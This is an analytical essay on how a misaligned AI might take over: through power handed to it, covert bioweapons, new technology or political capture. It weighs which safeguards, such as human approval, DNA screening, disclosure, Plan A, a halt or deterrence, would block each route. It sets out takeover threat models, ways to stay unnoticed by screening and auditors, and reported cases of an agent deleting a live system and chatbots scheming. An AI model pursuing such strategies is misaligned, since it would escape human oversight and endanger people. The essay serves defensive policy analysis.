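### Could an AI do better by obeying the law?

In a comment on the earlier post, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI might get more of what it wants by lawful means. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. He argues that war is wasteful and that other AIs would have reason to fight back. He adds that people live among billions who do not share their values, yet violent attempts to take over the world are rare.

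In the formula, this is an argument that *B* is high. Kokotajlo replied that by describing these downsides and risks, Barnett was denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett disagreed, saying that a takeover can be easy and still not be worth attempting. Another reader thought *B* would be close to zero, since a misaligned AI would share almost none of our values and could not count on people to reward it later.

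Barnett's argument is strongest against the covert weapons story. U3 runs profitable companies and might have gained a great deal by continuing to run them. But its wealth would be insecure as long as its developer could retrain it, so lawful trade would tempt it only if the law protected both its property and its goals. The argument hardly applies to the story of handed-over power, where the AI gains nearly everything with permission, and Barnett concedes that it does not cover a peaceful handover.

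### Who keeps the power stations running?

An AI that removed people would still need electricity, new chips and repairs. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks one could plausibly exist within five to ten years.

The stories solve this maintenance problem in different ways.

| Story | Who does the physical work | Main doubt |
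|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Robots that people help to build before the attack | Whether there could be enough of them by 2030 |
| Clymer's story | Surviving helpers, then robots | Whether the right people survive |
| "AGI Ruin" | Self-replicating machines | Whether an AI could make the first one quickly |
| Sable | People, until robots or nanotechnology can replace them | Whether people would go on running the AI for that long |

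Political capture avoids the problem as long as the AI is content to rule, because workers keep doing their jobs for a government they consider their own.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

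Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies, especially the hands, are also far from good enough, and that robots break down too often. A robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Six years earlier, he visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well. He expected them to be everywhere by now, but they are still uncommon.

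According to Cotra, manufacturers are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after just over 13. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra's ten-year timeline is therefore plausible if an AI population can manage with about 10 million robots, or if output more than doubles each year. Specialised machines could also do much of the work.

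Cotra and Lee also discuss knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her answer works for gradual automation like that in *AI 2027*, but much less well for U3, which attacks within months.

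U3 depends on human survivors, and there may be enough of them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AIs, and about 240 million are still alive when Clymer's war ends. But the survivors must also have the skills U3 needs and be where it needs them. If a chip factory depended on five specialists and 3% of people survived at random, the chance that at least one specialist survived would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. U3 can improve those odds by protecting the workers it needs, but only if it has already identified them.

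A misaligned AI could be dangerous even while it still needs some people's help. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI would need, because once it needs only a few thousand, it could find willing defectors or force people to work. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low before robots can do everything, since mines, forests and cables all over the world need somebody nearby to do the last 1% of the work.

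### Do the robots have to come first?

One writer on an online forum argues that an AI without nanotechnology must build robots before it can kill everyone. But if it builds them openly, people will see them and may bomb the factories. The writer therefore expects the AI to capture a country first, use it to build robots, and only then attack.

Several readers proposed shortcuts. An AI with a single remote-controlled robot and some solar panels might build more robots from salvaged parts, and the panels could last for decades. It could also make chips with simpler machines that companies reject as too slow. Others replied that the robots would wear out before they could make new chips, and that each one built from scrap would be less reliable than the last. Their objection seems stronger, since the plan leaves almost no room for accidents, so an AI able to wait would have no reason to try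 it.

The argument holds for killing everyone, but an AI can take over without doing that. It can control people first and then build robots with their help, as U3 does. Having to build in the open may not be a great obstacle either. In *AI 2027* governments want the factories, so the AI doesn't need to hide them.

A self-sufficient AI might still lose a war. Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage in which every country relies entirely on an automated military, and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. Armies could reach that stage only by repeatedly choosing machines over soldiers, so the AI would still need people to hand it power.

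### Institutional compromise and its signs

An AI might gain too much influence inside an institution without breaking in. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "institutional compromise". Under economic or political pressure, an institution gives an AI access to powerful systems, such as military logistics or an energy grid. The AI then exploits or mishandles that access and causes serious harm.

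One example is an AI that manages supplies for a defence ministry. It pursues efficiency so aggressively that it starts making purchases its commanders never intended, and its explanations satisfy anyone who asks. After six months the ministry cannot easily work without it. The danger becomes clear only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies. Although this AI is not trying to take power, a ministry that failed to notice the AI's mistakes would probably also miss a misaligned AI preparing a takeover.

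Chin also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. Institutional compromise is closer to the gradual kind, though a single AI can cause it. Handed-over power in *AI 2027* has features of both, because an AI with a plan becomes embedded in the economy and the army before it attacks.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that AIs already have the abilities needed for institutional compromise. As a small example, they cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts. The monthly number rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. These incidents show that deception and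 disregard for instructions occur outside laboratories, but not how often AIs scheme, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones.

Bollinger and colleagues propose looking for signs of compromise in public records and statements. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation.

| Proposed sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Purchases go to fewer and fewer suppliers | Those suppliers are cheaper |
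| Spending departs from the stated strategy | Priorities have changed |
| Contract changes keep widening what the AI may do | The AI works well |
| Leaders stop saying "AI-assisted" and start saying "AI-driven" | Marketing |
| The institution employs fewer safety staff | Budget cuts |

The rarer compromise is, the more likely it is that a sign of it has an innocent explanation. Suppose one institution in a thousand is compromised, and a sign appears in 80% of those and in 5% of the others (again invented figures). Only about 1.6% of the institutions with the sign would be compromised. If two such signs appeared independently, the figure would rise to about 20%, which would justify an inspection but not shutting anything down.

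The best evidence of a compromise is usually inside the institution, where an auditor could compare the AI's recommendations with what its managers wanted. Bollinger and colleagues say outsiders are unlikely to catch a compromise directly, because the AI has permission for everything it uses. They based their proposals largely on 14 expert interviews and could not test the proposals on real cases, because nobody has confirmed one.

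They also suggest watching the people who use the AI. As it proves useful, its operators check its work less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to give up. For Agent-5, whose advice is nearly always good, this growing reliance might be the most revealing sign.

Outsiders are more likely to detect the AI if it acquires computing power or money beyond what its institution gave it, because this may leave records with cloud providers and banks. Such records might expose U3, which buys computing power on the open internet. Agent-5 would leave far fewer, because companies and governments give it what it needs.

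## Which safeguards answer which pathway

A safeguard stops a takeover only if it takes away something the AI needs. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, does not protect a president from bad advice. Broader measures act earlier, by changing which AIs developers build and who can inspect them. They could block several pathways at once but require much more from governments.

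### Handed-over power: human approval and reversible delegation

In *AI 2027*, people lose control of the army when generals accept weapons that act without a person's approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that military safeguards should leave time to verify information, deliberate and hold back before anyone does something irreversible. Such a rule could interrupt the takeover in 2028, when Agent-5 warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons. Officers who had to check the warning against sources outside Agent-5's control would have a chance to find out how much of it was true.

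Human approval can easily become a formality. If an air defence system makes 1,000 decisions during a ten-minute attack, and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the army would need 500 officers on duty. With fewer, it would have to let them approve some decisions unread or give up the speed it bought the system for. Requiring human approval is more practical for rare and grave decisions, such as starting a war.

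Delegation is reversible as long as people can still do the work themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society can lose that ability without deciding to. Each step saves time or money, people forget how to do the work, and switching off the AI becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. An army could guard against this by keeping trained staff and regularly holding exercises without the AI. If a unit could no longer complete them, its commanders would know they had delegated too much. This safeguard would work even against a patient AI like Agent-5, because it doesn't depend on catching the AI misbehaving.

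Competition is the main obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern army without AI would be no match for one that had it, so a government that limits only itself takes a risk. The generals in *AI 2027* give up control for this reason. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries should agree on how to communicate about military AI before they deploy autonomous weapons. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Washington and Beijing might have learned over a direct line that both countries' AIs were making the same argument, provided neither AI handled the calls.

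That proposal, from June 2026, still called for AI researchers and arms control specialists to set up formal ways of working together. Ordinary AI laws may not help much here because, as Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) points out, safety rules exempt a government's military by default, along with the companies that work closely with it. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI developers at least left decisions to people.

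### Covert weapons: screening, biodefence and crisis communication

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, needs supplies for its laboratories. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can check who the customer is and whether the order contains a dangerous sequence. A company could delay a weapon by refusing an order, and could expose the whole project by reporting it.

The United States made this voluntary practice mandatory for some customers on 5 November 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, until October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that the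 agency responsible would get enough money to do the work.

The policy would probably miss U3 because U3 funds its research through private companies. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could close this gap and that the legal text is already written. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but told *Science* that some of its key terms were vague and that he hoped suppliers would start screening every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover machines already in use.

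Other countries may also adopt screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier would raise an alarm 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If failures were independent, three such orders would all go undetected only about 2% of the time (0.28³). A buyer who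 knew which suppliers were careless would avoid detection much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers unsure which suppliers those are.

AI can also weaken screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden mark in proteins designed with AI, so that suppliers can be more confident about what they are making. The mark would help with customers whose design tools add it, but not against U3, which could write its own tools.

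If screening fails, governments must detect the disease and limit its spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises in which RAND explored this problem with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended on a few disputed judgements, such as whether AI merely amplifies biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

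The scenario is about human misuse, so it offers little guidance on how to fight an AI. Early warning would give people more time to isolate, but U3 would still have its hidden bases. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND series, in which participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. These measures are closer to what people in Clymer's story lack.

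Crisis communication could also spoil U3's plan to provoke a war between the United States and China. If officials had compared their evidence directly, they might have avoided the war. But U3 does not depend on the war, and it could forge messages on any channel it controlled.

### Novel technology: why its proponents ask for a halt

Biodefence works because people know roughly what a disease does, but nobody can stockpile a defence against a machine that no human has thought of. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They argue that some technologies permanently favour the attacker, while others would eventually favour the defender but allow attacks before defences are ready. For example, AIs might learn to break into power stations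 before other AIs had finished securing them. A superintelligence might also open up new fields, such as advanced nanotechnology. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

If that is right, the only reliable time to intervene is before a developer builds the AI. Halting development would stop the scenario in "AGI Ruin" at its first step, whatever the AI might have invented later.

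The argument is strongest if an AI could develop such a technology within days, because general precautions would fail against an invention that fast. If the AI needed years of experiments, as critics of the nanotechnology example expect, it would need buildings, equipment and suppliers, which inspectors could look for without knowing what they were for. DNA screening might catch some of the early work if the technology began with biology.

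### Political capture: disclosure, independent advice and loyalty checks

An AI that rules through a leader depends on the leader trusting it and on other people not knowing how much influence it has. A government could adopt a rule requiring it to publish which AIs it consults and for which decisions. Journalists and legislators might then notice early that one AI was advising every office. They still could not tell whether the leader was making the decisions, and a captured government might repeal the rule.

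Leaders who consult several independent AIs can compare their advice. In an 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo imagines a future in which many companies sell equally capable AIs, and transparency rules work like ingredient labels on food. A president who consulted several of these AIs could ask why only one kept recommending the same person for promotion. This safeguard fails if the AIs share a flaw from similar training, or if the government merges their developers, as it does in the story about the company chief with secretly loyal AIs.

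Kokotajlo wants developers to publish almost everything about how they train AIs except conversations with customers, including exactly what values they give the AIs, so that secret loyalties can be checked for. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. The company chief would have found it much harder to plant a loyalty if outsiders could read his training records. Publication would help less against a goal that emerged by accident.

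Practice in 2026 falls far short of this. Kokotajlo says AI companies are secretive for competitive and public relations reasons. Albania's decree on its AI minister, Diella, is a more modest check, because voters and courts at least know which human to hold accountable.

### Outside assessment of developers

Every pathway begins inside a developer, so outside assessors could help with all of them. METR used internal data for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, and other outsiders reviewed the company's judgement about biological weapons. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework".

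*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) suggests requiring risk assessments by outsiders with comprehensive access before a company deploys its AI. It lists these assessments among the measures that plausibly reduce the danger from both misaligned AIs and people who misuse AI. In these stories, assessment before deployment could be too late, because Agent-4 and U3 both do their damage while the developer is using them internally. Outsiders would have to assess them before that internal use began.

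Assessors also need a test that the AI cannot fake. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin, Eli Lifland suggested that by 2028 people's ability to evaluate alignment might matter more than their ability to build an aligned AI themselves. A misaligned AI would have to keep them from finding a good way to evaluate alignment, possibly for years. Somebody must also act on the findings, which OpenBrain's committee failed to do, so assessors may need the power to do more than advise.

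### Four broad strategies

Four proposals try to deal with superintelligence as a whole, and they rely on very different means.

| Strategy | Who has to act | What happens to the most capable AIs | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China, then others | Development slows, and superintelligence arrives around 2040 | Inspectors who can find nearly all AI chips |
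| International halt | The same countries, with worldwide enforcement | Development stops, possibly for decades | Limits on both chips and research |
| Defensive technology | Companies, scientists and individuals | Development continues, with a possible emergency pause | Defences that arrive before the attacks |
| Deterrence | Rival governments | Each country avoids a bid for dominance | A believable threat of sabotage |

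**Plan A.** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to avoid a sudden intelligence explosion, make AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible. Neither country has to trust the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they jointly control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

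In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres. If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, because otherwise they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before.

Plan A does not go slower, because agreements break down over time. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which makes a hidden project easier every year.

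Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even then. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. In July 2026 Axios listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles, and Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development had already criticised the plan. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Early steps might include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting how much computing power companies spend on research.

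The plan also ends with people deliberately handing over power. Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar decisions, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. If the researchers were wrong, this would repeat the handover in *AI 2027* about a decade later. They would have better grounds for confidence than OpenBrain's committee had, because rival countries would have checked years of their open research, but the power would be just as hard to take back.

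Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development before anyone builds a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for this. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

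The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would defeat a limit on computing power. Training an AI of a given ability has needed about a third as many operations each year. At that rate, a model like DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the limit after

ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years,

and one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fit after about 4.2 years. Governments would therefore have to watch researchers as well as data centres, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

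They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also warned in 2025 that a halt has to come before developers train an AI that can do much of AI research, because after that governments would need to control how people use existing AIs as well as how they train new ones. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close or may already have passed. A halt that began now would probably have to be more intrusive than the one in the draft.

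Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any voluntary halt would hold, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. To address this, Scher and colleagues rely on inspections, sanctions and, ultimately, countries' willingness to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues are equally doubtful about Plan A's central idea of using expert-level AIs to solve alignment, since those AIs may be misaligned or too weak.

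Buterin proposes speeding up defensive technologies, such as air filters, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking information, without giving more power to a central authority. In an imagined pandemic in 2042, cheap air testers show when people should put on a mask or stay at home, and about 60% do so. If those people neither caught nor spread the virus, each case would cause 40% as many new infections as it otherwise would. The outbreak would then die out if air filtering had already cut new infections to below 2.5 per case.

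Defences like these would make covert weapons much less attractive, and they would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone. Yudkowsky doubts that people will build them in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asked where to find the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Kokotajlo adds that some dangers have no practical passive defence. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour.

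Buterin takes seriously the objection that superintelligence may arrive before the defences do. *d/acc* proposes making people, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, legally liable for harm that AIs cause. Liability would encourage better security, but it can't deter a disaster that leaves no court to award damages. If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI systems would contain a chip that shuts them down unless three international bodies all sign a weekly approval, and these chips would have to be installed years before the emergency.

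**Deterrence.** Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country racing to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. The main advantage of deterrence over Plan A and the halt is that it needs no treaty.

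The obvious danger of deterrence is war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence works only if governments believe their rivals would act, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. It adds that the risk of war is not a decisive objection, because an unrestrained race also increases that risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critics including two RAND researchers who wrote about the risks of preventive attack.

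Deterrence is also weaker if an AI is already misaligned, because it depends on each government judging its rival's intentions correctly, and U3 starts a war by corrupting that judgement. Countries ready to attack each other's data centres would be easier for U3 to provoke. Deterrence also does nothing about an AI that both sides trust, such as Consensus-1.

### When safeguards conflict: one project or many?

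A government could make oversight easier by merging all its advanced AI work into one project. Inspectors would have a single place to watch, and the project would not be tempted to cut corners to beat a domestic rival. But there would also be no domestic rival to check the power of whoever ran it. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a merger helps to solve alignment but leaves a few dozen people in charge of the world. In the company chief's story, a similar merger helps him take power.

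Better alignment can increase the danger of people misusing AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator has little use for an AI that ignores his orders. The methods that make AIs obedient are also general, so anyone who controls an AI can use them to give it new goals. An AI that readily accepts correction, as many safety researchers want, would also accept it from the wrong person.

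A simple formula shows how the two dangers interact. Let *m* be the chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and *s* the chance that people use AI to seize power if that does not happen. The total risk is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one central project has a 40% risk of AI takeover (*m*) and a 20% risk that humans seize power if the AI does not (*s*). The risk of a human seizure is then 0.6 × 20% = 12%, and the total risk is 52%. If better alignment cuts *m* to 10%, the risk of a human seizure rises to 18%, but the total falls to 28%, so alignment is still well worth having. It would increase the total risk only if it also made the AI so much easier to misuse that *s* rose above about 47%.

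The same formula can compare one project with several. Suppose three competing developers have a 30% risk of AI takeover because they hurry, but *s* is only 5% because they keep one another in check. Their total risk is 33.5%, slightly higher than the central project's 28%. If the central project's *s* were 30% instead of 20%, its total would be 37% and competition would be safer. The two options are equally risky when the central project's *s* is about 26%. Nobody can measure these chances well enough to say whether a real project would be above or below that figure.

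The way other countries might react makes centralisation less attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack or sabotage an American project to build superintelligence rather than wait to see who controls it. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson argued that several projects are safer than one if a single aligned AI among them could help people defend themselves. Releasing powerful AIs to everyone would spread power further, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that it would also let more people misuse them.

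Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would centralise chips and let governments monitor researchers, which an authoritarian could abuse. They think the present course is worse, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Plan A tries to avoid the choice by sharing inspection while leaving many companies in business, with each country regulating its own. This is probably the best compromise on offer, but it depends heavily on the inspectors. They would have to decide whether a few thousand missing chips indicate a clerical error or a secret project, and governments would have strong reasons to influence that decision. One reader of the announcement doubted that the companies would stay independent. He argued that if politicians believed superintelligence was coming, they would take the companies over.

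The ratings in the final table assume that governments and companies have fully implemented each safeguard. They show what each safeguard could do, not how likely it is to be implemented. "Strong" means that the safeguard would block a step the pathway requires. "Partial" means that it would delay the AI or stop only some versions of the pathway.

| Safeguard | Handed-over power | Covert weapons | Novel technology | Political capture |
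|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval and reversible delegation | Strong: people keep command of the army | None: the AI needs no official role | None: the AI needs no official role | Partial: a captured leader could change the rules |
| Crisis communication | Partial: rivals can compare what their AIs tell them | Partial: it is harder to provoke a war, but the AI may not need one | None: the AI needs no war | None: the AI works inside one government |
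| DNA screening | None: the AI already controls industry | Partial: it could expose the project but has gaps | Partial: it helps only if the work begins with biology | None: the AI needs no weapon |
| Biodefence and early warning | None: the AI already commands the army | Partial: more people survive, but the AI is still free | None: nobody knows what to prepare for | None: the AI needs no weapon |
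| Disclosure and independent advice | Partial: people notice their growing reliance on one AI | None: the AI hides its work from everyone | None: the AI needs no leader's trust | Strong: no single AI becomes indispensable, if the advisers are truly independent |
| Outside assessment of developers | Partial: leaders may ignore the findings | Partial: the AI may fake the evidence | Partial: it must happen before the AI first runs | Partial: it finds planted loyalties more easily than accidental goals |
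| Plan A | Strong until about 2040, when people hand over power deliberately | Strong: an escaped AI would find few unmonitored chips | Strong: superintelligence waits for a solution to alignment | Partial: leaders still take advice from expert-level AIs |
| International halt | Strong: nobody builds an AI able to run an army and an economy | Strong: nobody trains an AI like U3 | Strong: nobody builds the inventor | Partial: a leader could still come to depend on an existing AI |
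| Defensive technology | Partial: it helps only if the AI does not control production | Strong: an attack would probably fail or not seem worth trying | Partial: general defences might blunt an unknown attack | Partial: people could detect some manipulation |
| Deterrence | Partial: it slows the race but not the army's reliance on AI | Partial: a rival could disable the project but miss hidden copies | Partial: it buys time while large projects are easy to find | Partial: it discourages the lead that makes one country worth capturing |
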